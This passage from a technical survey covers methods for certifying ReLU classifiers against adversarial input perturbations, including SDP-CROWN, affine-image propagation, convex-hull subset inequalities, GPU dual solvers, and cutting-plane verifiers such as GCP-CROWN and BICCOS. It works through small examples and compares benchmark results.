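When the input to the two-neuron network with z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies in a disc of radius ε around 0, the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is still 2ε, at x = (ε, 0). Each pre-activation value ranges from −√2ε to √2ε, so the two upper lines add up to x₁ + √2ε, and the bound is about 2.41ε. The two lines are both exact only at the corners of the square that these limits define, and no input in the disc reaches a corner.

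### One offset for the whole layer

Consider a layer of n neurons with pre-activation values v₁, …, vₙ. The backward pass arrives at this layer with a coefficient cᵢ for each output. SDP-CROWN needs slopes gᵢ and an offset h such that

Σᵢ cᵢ ReLU(vᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ + h whenever |v − v̂| ≤ ρ,

where v̂ and ρ are now the centre and radius of a ball that contains the layer's pre-activation values. The slopes come from ordinary bound propagation, and only the offset is new.

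The best offset for given slopes is the maximum of Σᵢ (cᵢ ReLU(vᵢ) − gᵢvᵢ) over the ball. To relax this problem, Chiu and colleagues split each vᵢ into a positive part pᵢ and a negative part qᵢ, where vᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ, pᵢ ≥ 0, qᵢ ≥ 0, and pᵢqᵢ = 0. The constraints contain no products of variables from different neurons, so the SDP needs only a 3 × 3 matrix for each neuron, built from (1, pᵢ, qᵢ). Only the ball constraint links these matrices, and it needs a single multiplier λ.

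The dual of this SDP gives a formula for h, which a short calculation also yields. The quantity ρ² − |v − v̂|² is at least 0 in the ball, so adding λ/2 times this quantity to the objective cannot lower the maximum. The sum then separates into one term per neuron:

aᵢpᵢ + bᵢqᵢ − (λ/2)(pᵢ² + qᵢ²), with aᵢ = cᵢ − gᵢ + λv̂ᵢ and bᵢ = gᵢ − λv̂ᵢ.

Only one of pᵢ and qᵢ can be non-zero, so each term is at most max(aᵢ, bᵢ, 0)²/(2λ). Adding the constant that remains from the ball gives

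h = ½ · [λ(ρ² − |v̂|²) + (1/λ) · Σᵢ max(aᵢ, bᵢ, 0)²].

This offset is valid for every positive λ.

If the ball is centred at 0, the best λ has a closed form. Let mᵢ = max(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0). The new offset is ρ·√(m₁² + … + mₙ²), and the ordinary offset is ρ·(m₁ + … + mₙ). The new offset is never larger, and it is smaller by a factor of √n when all the mᵢ are equal. Chiu and colleagues prove that no smaller offset is valid for the same slopes.

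In the two-neuron network, the weights stretch every input vector by √2, so the pre-activation values fill a disc of radius √2ε. Both coefficients are 1 and both slopes are ½, so m₁ = m₂ = ½:

| | Offset | Bound on z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary propagation | √2ε · (½ + ½) = 1.41ε | 2.41ε |
| SDP-CROWN | √2ε · √(¼ + ¼) = ε | 2ε |

The new bound equals the true maximum. For 100 neurons with the same coefficients and a ball of radius 1 around 0, the ordinary offset is 50 and the new one is 5.

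### Through several layers

Each hidden layer needs its own ball. A weight matrix W stretches distances by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, and a ReLU never moves two points further apart. The centre can therefore be the layer's pre-activation vector at x̄, and the radius is ρ times the spectral norms of all weight matrices up to that layer. (The formula for the centre in the paper multiplies the weight matrices and leaves out the ReLUs, which in general gives the wrong centre if a neuron is inactive at x̄.)

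The backward pass then works as usual, with h as the offset at each layer. The slopes come from α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that tunes the lower lines by gradient steps. SDP-CROWN tunes the λ of each hidden layer together with these slopes, in 300 steps of the optimiser Adam. ConvLarge, the largest test network, has six hidden layers, so SDP-CROWN adds only six parameters per margin.

Chiu and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes −|x₁ − x₂| on the disc of radius 1 around (1, 1). Ordinary propagation gives a lower bound of −2, and SDP-CROWN gives −√2, which is exact. However, ordinary propagation takes its neuron limits from interval arithmetic in this example. It would also give −√2 if the limits were computed from linear expressions over the disc. The gain in the two-neuron network above does not depend on how the neuron limits are computed, because they are already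 exact.

### Tests on networks with small weights

Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on 200 images each, after retraining all nine to keep the product of the spectral norms small. This product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the distance between two inputs can grow on the way to the output. The product alone gives a simple certificate, because it limits how much a perturbation can change the right class's lead in score. If the lead is larger than that limit, no attack succeeds.

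The table gives the certified share of all images and the average time per image for four of the nine networks. GCP-CROWN adds cuts and branch and bound to α-CROWN, with a limit of 300 seconds. The neuron counts include inputs and outputs.

| Network | Neurons | ρ | Withstood PGD | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Lipschitz product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5%, 2.5 s | 1.5%, 1.2 s | 41%, 173 s | 29% |
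| ConvSmall, MNIST | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5%, 12 s | 0%, 17 s | 19.5%, 248 s | 77.5% |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5%, 16 s | 0%, 8.7 s | 3%, 290 s | 33% |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5%, 73 s | 2.5%, 47 s | 6%, 286 s | 47.5% |

On the three convolutional networks, α-CROWN certifies almost nothing, and SDP-CROWN comes within 3 to 10 points of the PGD limit. But the Lipschitz product, which takes about a second to compute for the whole network, achieves most of SDP-CROWN's certified accuracy. On ConvLarge, SDP-CROWN leads α-CROWN by 61 points and the Lipschitz product by 16.

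A full semidefinite solver finished on only one of the nine networks, the MLP. On that network, the low-rank method of Chiu and Zhang certified 53%, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN, but took about 18 minutes per image. A linear program with the tightest neuron limits certified 9% in 75 seconds. The paper's abstract describes SDP-CROWN's tightness as approaching that of SDP methods, but the gap in the only direct comparison is 20 points.

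The retraining favours SDP-CROWN, whose balls grow with the spectral norms. It also lowers accuracy, and the three MNIST networks classify only 79% to 89.5% of images correctly. The radii are also small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a radius of 8/255 who changes one colour value of one pixel by eight of its 255 brightness steps can change nothing else.

### Two remaining sources of looseness

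*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways in which SDP-CROWN loses tightness on networks without this training.

One limitation is that SDP-CROWN can use an ellipsoid instead of a ball only if the ellipsoid's axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. For example, the layer v₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2, v₂ = (3x₁ − x₂)/2 turns the disc of radius 1 into a tilted ellipse with an area of 3.1. SDP-CROWN's enclosing ellipse has an area of 5.1, and its enclosing disc has an area of 8.2. When two neurons compute nearly the same sum, their values lie close to a diagonal line, and an axis-parallel ellipse that encloses them also contains many points far from that line.

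The other is the slopes. SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN, which chooses upper lines for a box. Suppose we maximise ReLU(v₁) + ReLU(v₂) over the disc of radius 1 around (−½, −½). The true maximum is ½. Both neurons range from −1.5 to 0.5, so the upper lines have slope ¼:

| Method | Slope | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary propagation | ¼ | 0.85 |
| SDP-CROWN, best λ | ¼ | 0.73 |
| Same formula with free slopes, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

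The formula for h holds for any slopes, so the new method optimises them too.

### Propagating the affine image

The 2026 method constructs the set by intersecting three descriptions of a layer's pre-activation values: the neuron limits, the upright ellipsoid, and the affine image. The affine image is the exact result of applying the layer's weights and constants to an ellipsoid that contains the previous layer's outputs. The first layer needs no approximation because the input ball is already an ellipsoid. In deeper layers, any error in the previous layer's ellipsoid carries over to the affine image.

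The bound has the same form as before, but each neuron has its own multiplier λᵢ. Without the terms for the neuron limits and the upright ellipsoid, the offset is

h = ½ · [σ + Σᵢ (max(aᵢ, bᵢ, 0)²/λᵢ − λᵢv̂ᵢ²)],

with λᵢ in place of λ in aᵢ and bᵢ. The number σ must be at least as large as Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ − v̂ᵢ)² anywhere in the affine image. If all the λᵢ are equal and the set is a ball, σ = λρ² and the formula becomes that of SDP-CROWN.

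The smallest valid σ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix M = D·Wᵀ·Λ·W·D, where the diagonal matrices D and Λ contain the half-axes of the previous ellipsoid and the λᵢ, respectively. Requiring σ to be at least this eigenvalue is a semidefinite constraint on a dense matrix, which would be too slow to enforce in every step. Chiu and colleagues instead use a simpler upper bound on the eigenvalue, the largest row sum of absolute values in M. Multiplying each entry Mᵢⱼ by lⱼ/lᵢ, for any positive numbers l₁, l₂, …, leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but can reduce the largest row sum, so the method tunes these numbers as well.

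Row sums are a good estimate when the off-diagonal entries are small or few. In a convolutional layer, the entry for two inputs can be non-zero only if the filter covers both at some position. With 4 × 4 filters, each input interacts only with a 7 × 7 neighbourhood, and the GPU code computes only these entries.

### Comparison with SDP-CROWN

On the nine networks from 2025, the new method certifies 2 to 11.5 points more than SDP-CROWN in similar or less time. These gains probably come mostly from the free slopes. They cannot come from the affine image, because these experiments use the same balls as SDP-CROWN.

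The gains are larger on five networks without Lipschitz training, whose spectral norms have a product between 325 and 1,132. Here the method uses the affine image in the first layer, and SDP-CROWN also receives the neuron limits. Branch and bound stopped after 150 seconds. BICCOS is another verifier that combines α-CROWN with cuts and branch and bound.

| Network, training | ρ | Withstood PGD | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with branch and bound | BICCOS |
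|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.15 | 98% | 42%, 8 s | 69%, 10 s | 86.5%, 27 s | 30.5%, 112 s |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5% | 33%, 8 s | 90.5%, 4 s | 96.5%, 7 s | 3.5%, 147 s |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5%, 7 s | 51.5%, 21 s | 61.5%, 40 s | 25%, 104 s |
| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 63.5% | 9%, 8 s | 39.5%, 25 s | 49%, 49 s | 13.5%, 123 s |
| CNN-A-Adv4, CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 53% | 14.5%, 7 s | 37.5%, 21 s | 42%, 43 s | 13.5%, 116 s |

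The Lipschitz product certifies no images on any of the five networks. A separate comparison of bounds on such networks at different radii shows that free slopes tighten SDP-CROWN's bounds, the affine image tightens them further, and tuning the numbers lᵢ gives the tightest bounds.

The branch-and-bound version computes the affine-image term once, for the unsplit problem, and keeps its multipliers fixed in all subproblems. This saves time but probably leaves the later bounds somewhat looser than they could be.

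These five networks are much smaller than ConvLarge. Each has two convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer, and the largest have fewer than 10,000 neurons. The experiments therefore don't show how the affine image performs on a large network with ordinary training. They also include no full SDP solver.

### Box perturbations

Neither paper tests box perturbations, which change every coordinate by at most ε. Chiu and colleagues consider ordinary propagation essentially optimal for boxes as long as it bounds each neuron separately. But it does not use the coupling between neurons, which the full SDP uses for boxes too.

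One can apply SDP-CROWN to a box by enclosing the box in a ball. In the two-neuron network, this ball has radius √2ε and the pre-activation values lie in a disc of radius 2ε. The offset is then √2ε and the bound is (1 + √2)ε, which equals the full SDP's bound and is tighter than the 3ε from ordinary propagation. On the random networks of Raghunathan and colleagues, the same calculation gives a bound of at most √m·√d·‖W‖, the same limit derived earlier for the full SDP.

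In these examples, the weights mix all inputs evenly and all outputs count equally. If the objective is a single neuron ReLU(x₁) and the image has 784 pixels, the ordinary offset is ε/2, but using the ball raises it to 14ε. Chiu and colleagues derive a version that also uses the neuron limits, which would prevent this loss. But for an MNIST image with ε = 0.1, the ball's radius is 2.8, almost three times the largest in their tests, so the ball might add little to those limits.

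The affine-image bound extends directly to boxes. The box version replaces the single number σ with one number per input, much as the 2018 SDP has one quadratic constraint per input. Chiu and colleagues prove that this version is valid but report no measurements for it.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, handle box perturbations differently. They add variables for selected products of neuron values to the triangle program and require only 2 × 2 blocks of the matrix to be positive semidefinite, so that the square of each product is at most the product of the two squares. The program still needs a solver, but it couples neurons without a large semidefinite constraint. They report that it certifies more images than the linear program and is orders of magnitude faster than the SDP on a fully connected MNIST network.

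## Using the exponential family a few inequalities at a time

The subset inequalities of Anderson and colleagues contain a 0/1 variable δ for each neuron. A mixed integer solver needs δ to branch on, but bound propagation uses only the neurons' inputs and outputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe the same single-neuron convex hull without δ and use the resulting inequalities in both a linear program and bound propagation.

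### The convex hull without the 0/1 variable

Take a neuron with positive weights wᵢ, constant b, and inputs xᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ. For a set I of inputs, let v(I) be the pre-activation value when every input in I is at its lower limit and every other input is at its upper limit. Adding an input to I can only lower this value. Theorem 1 of Tjandraatmadja et al. uses the pairs (I, h) for which v(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative when input h joins I. Each pair gives one inequality:

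z ≤ Σ_{i in I} wᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ) + v(I) · (x_h − l_h)/(u_h − l_h).

This is the subset inequality for I, with δ replaced by the position of x_h between its limits. For an unstable neuron, these inequalities, together with z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and the input limits, describe the convex hull exactly.

For the neuron with v = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 on the unit square, lowering either input from 1 to 0 makes v negative, so there are two pairs, both with an empty I. They give z ≤ 0.5x₁ and z ≤ 0.5x₂, the same inequalities that eliminating δ gave earlier.

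Each pair corresponds to an edge of the input box with v ≥ 0 at one end and v < 0 at the other. A neuron with d non-zero weights has at least d such edges and at most ⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉). For d = 16, this is between 16 and 8 · 12,870 = 102,960, while the version with δ always has 65,536 inequalities. Removing δ can therefore increase the number of inequalities or greatly reduce it. If the neuron is active at only one corner of the box, d inequalities are enough.

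The most violated inequality at a point can be found by sorting the inputs by their distance above their lower limits, as a fraction of their ranges. Inputs enter I in that order, lowest fraction first, until the next one would make v(I) negative, and that next input is h. At x = (0.3, 0.8) in the unit square, x₁ comes first, but adding it would make v(I) negative. I therefore stays empty, x₁ is the input h, and the inequality is z ≤ 0.5x₁ = 0.15. The triangle relaxation allows z to reach 0.275 at the same point.

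Sorting n inputs takes time proportional to n log n, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a linear-time method. Because separation is fast, the ellipsoid algorithm can optimise over this relaxation for a whole network in polynomial time, despite the number of inequalities. This guarantee is theoretical, and their implementation uses the simplex method instead.

### OptC2V and FastC2V

OptC2V computes each neuron's limits with a linear program. It solves the triangle relaxation, then adds the most violated inequality for every earlier neuron. It repeats this for three rounds, starting each solve from the previous solution. It removes the added inequalities before computing the next limit.

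FastC2V uses bound propagation, which keeps only one upper line per neuron, so it replaces lines instead of adding them:

1. A backward pass with the usual lines computes a bound and the input at which the final expression reaches it.
2. A forward pass computes a value for every neuron from that input, using the lines that the backward pass chose instead of the real ReLUs.
3. At each neuron, separation looks for an inequality that these values violate. If it finds one, that inequality becomes the neuron's new upper line.
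4. Another backward pass computes a new bound, and the method keeps the better of the two.

In the two-neuron network, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the usual lines give z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε. When x₁ = ε, any x₂ attains this bound. If the backward pass returns x = (ε, 0), the forward pass gives z₁ = z₂ = 1.5ε, and separation finds z₁ ≤ x₂ + ε and z₂ ≤ −x₂ + ε. Adding these two lines lowers the bound to 2ε, the true maximum. If the backward pass returns x = (ε, ε) instead, only the second neuron gets a new line, so the bound stays at 3ε and falls to 2ε one iteration later.

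The new line cuts off the old solution but can be looser elsewhere, so a replacement can make the bound worse. The method therefore keeps the best bound from all iterations. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues run only one iteration of replacements in their experiments.

### Results on the ERAN networks

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested both algorithms on networks from ERAN, a public verification toolbox, using the first 1,000 test images. They compared FastC2V with DeepPoly, which it starts from, and compared OptC2V with the triangle program. The table gives the number of images certified and the average time per image. The results for kPoly, which relaxes groups of k neurons in a layer jointly, come from an earlier paper.

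| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle program | OptC2V | kPoly | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100, MNIST | 160, 0.7 s | 279, 8.7 s | 201, 51 s | 429, 137 s | 441 | 842 |
| 9×100, MNIST | 182, 1.4 s | 269, 19 s | 223, 386 s | 384, 759 s | 369 | 820 |
| 6×200, MNIST | 292, 2.4 s | 477, 25 s | 344, 218 s | 601, 403 s | 574 | 901 |
| 9×200, MNIST | 259, 5.6 s | 392, 57 s | 307, 2,825 s | 528, 3,451 s | 506 | 911 |
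| ConvSmall, MNIST | 162, 0.9 s | 274, 5.3 s | 242, 23 s | 436, 55 s | 347 | 746 |
| ConvBig, MNIST | 652, 7.4 s | 691, 16 s | 743, 25 s | 771, 102 s | 736 | 831 |
| ConvSmall, CIFAR-10 | 359, 2.8 s | 390, 15 s | 373, 38 s | 398, 105 s | 399 | 482 |

FastC2V certifies more images than the full triangle program on six of the seven networks. The exception is ConvBig, the only one with certified training. On 9×200, FastC2V is also about 50 times as fast. A single well-chosen upper line can therefore work better than solving the triangle program exactly. OptC2V certifies more images than kPoly on five networks and slightly fewer on the other two. Reported times for kPoly range from 40 seconds to 8 minutes, but on different hardware.

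Tjandraatmadja and colleagues say OptC2V takes 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as the triangle program, but they measured a factor of 4 on ConvBig. Most of the hour per image on 9×200 is spent on the triangle program.

Batten and colleagues tested their layer-wise SDP on the first four networks at the same radii, using 100 images. It certified 75%, 35%, 92% and 42% of the images, compared with 43%, 38%, 60% and 53% for OptC2V. The SDP was far ahead on the two shallower networks, and OptC2V was ahead on 9×200. The two tests used different numbers of images, but the triangle program certified similar shares in both. OptC2V also benefits from computing every neuron's limits with its tight relaxation, while the SDP takes its limits from bound propagation. This could explain why OptC2V did better on the deeper networks.

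### A multiplier for every inequality

Both algorithms ran without a GPU, and OptC2V depends on a general linear programming solver. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) replaced that solver with two of their own. An earlier conference paper, *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* (2021), contains only the first.

They use the version of the relaxation with δ and work on its dual problem, which has one non-negative multiplier for each inequality. As in Dathathri and colleagues' method, any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. Computing the bound doesn't require an eigenvalue here, because the only constraints left on the variables are fixed limits. Each variable takes its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

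In the two-neuron network, using multiplier 1 for both z₁ ≤ x₂ + ε and z₂ ≤ −x₂ + ε gives

z₁ + z₂ + (x₂ + ε − z₁) + (−x₂ + ε − z₂) = 2ε.

With both multipliers at 0.9, the expression is 0.1(z₁ + z₂) + 1.8ε. Each output is at most 2ε, so the bound is 2.2ε, which is still valid but slightly looser.

The subset family has exponentially many inequalities, so the dual has exponentially many multipliers. De Palma and colleagues' two solvers use different methods to avoid storing them.

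Active Set keeps most multipliers at zero. It starts with only those for the big-M constraints and improves them by gradient steps. The derivative of the bound with respect to a multiplier depends on how much the current point violates the corresponding inequality, so the most promising multiplier to add is the one that Anderson and colleagues' separation method finds. In the main experiments, Active Set takes 500 steps on the big-M multipliers, then adds two subset inequalities per neuron every 450 steps, up to a total of seven. It adds them without waiting for the current multipliers to converge, because even the best multipliers need not lead to an optimal point of the linear program. Choosing the inequalities at random barely improves on the triangle bound.

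Active Set needs more memory as it adds inequalities. Saddle Point, the second solver, can use the whole family with memory proportional to the number of neurons, because the bound depends on the multipliers only through a few weighted sums per neuron. Saddle Point stores these sums and updates them with the Frank-Wolfe method, which moves a fraction of the way towards a corner of the feasible set at each step. De Palma and colleagues cap the total of each neuron's multipliers. At a corner of the resulting set, at most one multiplier per neuron is non-zero, and separation identifies it. Each step therefore adds one term to the stored sums, and the solver does not need to store which inequality the term came from.

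The cap can exclude the best multipliers, which makes the bound looser. De Palma and colleagues set the cap from the initial multipliers, since finding one guaranteed to be large enough could require solving the problem several times.

### Neuron limits and GPU computation

The subset family includes the big-M formulation's two upper limits, but with L and U computed by interval arithmetic on the previous layer. In deeper layers, this can make the subset inequalities looser than a big-M relaxation with tighter limits. De Palma and colleagues give an example with two hidden layers of two neurons each, where solving a linear program reduces one neuron's upper limit from 3 to 2.25. With the tighter limits, the big-M relaxation gives a lower bound of −1.23 on the output, compared with −1.29 for the subset inequalities alone. De Palma and colleagues therefore combine the subset inequalities with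 big-M constraints that use the tightest available limits.

Both solvers consist mostly of forward and backward passes through the network, so they run on a GPU with standard software. They can process all neurons of a layer and hundreds of branch-and-bound subproblems at once. Convolutional layers need special code because each neuron has its own subset I, so the filter's weights change from one position to the next. De Palma and colleagues cut the image into patches and apply a separate mask to the filter for each patch. On their test networks, this takes 16 to 64 times less memory and arithmetic than treating the layer as fully connected.

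### Bound quality against time

De Palma and colleagues tested Active Set on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, at ε = 5/255. They compared its bounds with those from Gurobi with one subset inequality per neuron. After 600 steps, Active Set gave better bounds on average in about a twentieth of the time, and more steps improved the bounds further. The GPU accounts for only part of this speed-up, since Active Set running on a CPU also gave better bounds than Gurobi in less time.

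Saddle Point gains little over the big-M bound in short runs but gets closer to Active Set in longer ones. Starting Saddle Point from a short Active Set run gives slightly better average bounds than Active Set alone in the same time. On an MNIST network with certified training, Active Set needed 2,500 steps to gain a similar advantage over Gurobi. On that network, the subset inequalities also improved less on the triangle bound.

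They then used the bounds within branch and bound, on 100 problems for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. Base has 3,172 ReLUs, Wide has 6,244 and Deep has 6,756. Earlier researchers had chosen the radius for each problem to make it difficult. The table gives the average time and the share of problems unfinished after an hour. The methods with Active Set or Saddle Point use the big-M bound, which is quick to compute, for subproblems that look easy.

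| Bounding method | Subproblems, Base | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M only | 68,582 | 827 s, 19% | 534 s, 12% | 253 s, 4% |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 10,449 | 415 s, 7% | 163 s, 3% | 200 s, 2% |
| Active Set, 600 steps | 4,806 | 360 s, 6% | 181 s, 3% | 148 s, 1% |
| Active Set, 1,650 steps | 7,485 | 463 s, 6% | 286 s, 3% | 251 s, 1% |
| Saddle Point, 4,000 steps | 4,860 | 435 s, 7% | 403 s, 3% | 483 s, 4% |
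| Gurobi, triangle and one inequality per neuron | 1,572 | 949 s, 15% | 762 s, 6% | 800 s, 2% |
| Gurobi as MIP solver, with subset inequalities | 226 | 3,228 s, 82% | 2,501 s, 64% | 3,339 s, 91% |

Even 100 steps of Active Set halve the average time on Base and cut it by more than two thirds on Wide. Increasing the steps to 600 helps on two of the networks, but with 1,650 steps the time rises again on all three. The method in the last row worked well in Anderson and colleagues' experiments, where the network had fewer than 700 ReLUs, but it fails on most problems on these larger networks. Its subproblem count is low mainly because it could process so few in an hour.

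### Grouping the inputs

The methods described so far choose inequalities while solving. The partition-based formulations of Tsay and colleagues instead fix a manageable part of the family in advance. They divide a neuron's inputs into k groups and treat the weighted sum of each group as a single input.

Let a_g be the weighted sum of group g, which lies between A_g and B_g. The extended formulation splits every input into an active and an inactive part. The partition-based formulation splits only the k sums:

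- a_g = p_g + q_g for every group g
- δA_g ≤ p_g ≤ δB_g and (1 − δ)A_g ≤ q_g ≤ (1 − δ)B_g
- z = Σ_g p_g + bδ and z ≥ 0
- Σ_g q_g + b(1 − δ) ≤ 0

Since q_g = a_g − p_g, a program needs only one new variable per group. Eliminating these variables as before gives 2ᵏ inequalities. They are the subset inequalities in which I contains either all or none of the inputs in each group, provided that A_g and B_g come from the input limits. One group therefore gives the big-M formulation, and one group per input gives the extended formulation. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the counts are:

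| Groups | New variables | Continuous variables in total | Inequalities after elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 786 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 787 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 789 | 16 |
| 28 | 28 | 813 | about 268 million |
| 784 | 784 | 1,569 | 2⁷⁸⁴ |

The total includes the 784 inputs and the output, but not δ. With a single group, the new variable is unnecessary because p = z − bδ, so the total is 785, as in big-M. For all 350 neurons of PGD-NN, four groups per neuron add 1,400 variables, compared with 181,800 in the extended formulation.

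The gain in tightness depends on the grouping. Suppose v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, with every input between −γ and γ. At the corner (γ, −γ, γ, −γ), the true output is 0, but big-M allows 2γ. With the groups {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the group sums are 2γ and −2γ, their largest and smallest possible values, and the formulation allows only 0. With the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, both sums are 0 and the formulation still allows 2γ. The results are reversed at the corner (γ, γ, −γ, −γ), so neither grouping is better everywhere.

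Grouping inputs also makes it possible to use dependencies between them. In a deeper layer, the inputs in a group may be unable to reach their upper limits at the same time. Maximising the group's sum over the earlier layers then gives a smaller B_g than adding the separate limits, and so a tighter formulation.

### Cuts across several neurons

Each subset inequality involves one neuron and its inputs. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) allows cuts that combine pre-activation values, outputs and δ variables from any number of hidden layers. In the earlier network with four inputs and four neurons, the subset inequalities describe each neuron perfectly but still give a bound of 8 on the sum of the outputs. The inequality z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ ≤ 6, which involves all four neurons, is valid there and would lower the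 bound to the true maximum of 6.

GCP-CROWN gives each cut a non-negative multiplier and adds the multiplier times the cut's slack to the margin. The backward pass then adds the cut's coefficients when it reaches the layers the cut involves. Coefficients of v and z need no special treatment, but those of δ do, because ordinary bound propagation has no δ.

GCP-CROWN handles δ with the two upper limits of the big-M formulation, z ≤ v − L(1 − δ) and z ≤ Uδ. The weighted average that cancels δ gives the upper line of the triangle. If a cut adds a term in δ, cancelling δ requires different weights, which change the line's slope. With L = −1 and U = 1, for example, the usual line is z ≤ (v + 1)/2. If the cut contributes −δ/2, the weights become ¼ and ¾, giving z − δ/2 ≤ (v + 1)/4. The bound is valid for all non-negative multipliers, so gradient steps on a GPU can tune them together with the slopes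 of the lower lines.

GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a commercial MIP solver. Zhang and colleagues noticed that such a solver could quickly solve some problems on which fast verifiers timed out, sometimes without branching. They run the solver on the CPU with branching switched off and collect its general-purpose cuts, while branch and bound runs on the GPU.

GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, taking less than 5 seconds on average. De Palma and colleagues probably used the same Base, Wide and Deep problems, and in their tests Active Set with 600 steps left 1% to 6% unfinished after an hour. On the harder oval21 benchmark, GCP-CROWN verified twice as many problems as the best tool in the 2021 verification competition. The comparison with Active Set is between whole verifiers on different hardware, so it doesn't measure what the cuts alone contribute.

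### Cuts from the search tree

On large networks, the MIP solver may return no cuts before the time limit. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduces BICCOS, a method that obtains cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself.

Suppose the search has proven a negative margin for every input that makes neurons 1 and 3 both inactive. Any remaining adversarial example must make at least one of them active, so δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1 holds wherever the verifier still has to search. In general, if a verified subproblem fixes the neurons in a set A as active and those in a set B as inactive, the cut is

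Σ_{i in A} δᵢ − Σ_{i in B} δᵢ ≤ |A| − 1.

These cuts remove real inputs that the verifier has already shown to be safe, so they are valid only for the property under test, unlike the subset inequalities, which hold for every input. The cuts contain only δ variables.

A cut does not help in the rest of the tree that produced it, because the other branches already satisfy it. In the two-neuron network with margin z₁ + z₂ − 2.5ε, if the search splits the first neuron, the inactive case has a bound of −0.5ε, which gives the cut δ₁ ≥ 1. The remaining case already assumes that the first neuron is active, so the cut adds nothing there. But a second tree that starts by splitting the second neuron produces δ₂ ≥ 1. With both cuts, z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2ε, so the margin is negative without further splits.

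BICCOS therefore first grows several shallow trees and shares cuts among them, then continues with only one. It also tries to shorten each cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to a verified bound and computing the bound again. If the bound is still negative, the remaining splits give a cut with fewer variables, which excludes more. A shortened cut can also help in the tree it came from.

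Zhou and colleagues reran the competing methods with the same branching rule and a 200-second limit. The table shows the share of problems each method verified. β-CROWN, the baseline, combines bound propagation with branch and bound but uses no cuts. The automatic version of BICCOS decides for each problem whether to use several trees and whether to add the MIP solver's cuts.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN, MIP solver's cuts | BICCOS, one tree | BICCOS, automatic | Upper limit |
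|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv, MNIST | 71.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix, CIFAR-10 | 42.5% | 47.5% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 53.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 47.5% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| oval22 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| cifar100-2024 | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 67.5% | 67.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 78.5% |

On oval22, most of the gain comes from the MIP solver's cuts. On the last two benchmarks, whose networks have millions of parameters, those cuts don't help, while the inferred cuts add 2.5 to 3 points. Large gaps to the upper limit remain on CNN-B-Adv and cifar100-2024. CNN-B-Adv comes from Dathathri and colleagues, whose first-order SDP method had certified 32.8% of a larger set of images on that network.

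Zhou and colleagues write that growing several trees significantly improves performance, but their measurements support this only weakly. Across ten benchmarks, growing several trees instead of one raised the share of instances verified by half a percentage point on two benchmarks and lowered it on four.

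## Why fast verifiers set both relaxations aside

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international competition in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026, relies on neither the semidefinite program nor the subset inequalities of Anderson and colleagues. It computes loose bounds by bound propagation and makes up for the looseness by splitting a problem into as many as hundreds of thousands of subproblems.

### The reasons authors give

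In 2019, Salman and colleagues named both relaxations as ways past the convex relaxation barrier. They cautioned that such methods trade speed for accuracy and are not strictly better than the layer-by-layer relaxation, but they did not object to the relaxations' size. For the subset inequalities, the claim that they are not strictly better can only refer to speed, because adding them to the triangle program never loosens its bound.

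Salman and colleagues also doubted how general the two relaxations are. They noted that the subset inequalities need more assumptions about the layers and more complex constraints, and they saw no clear way to extend the SDP from the ReLU to other functions such as max pooling. Max pooling is less of an obstacle than it seems, because z = max(a, b) holds exactly when z ≥ a, z ≥ b and (z − a)(z − b) = 0, which has the same form as the ReLU conditions. The objection is stronger for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which no finite list of quadratic constraints describes exactly.

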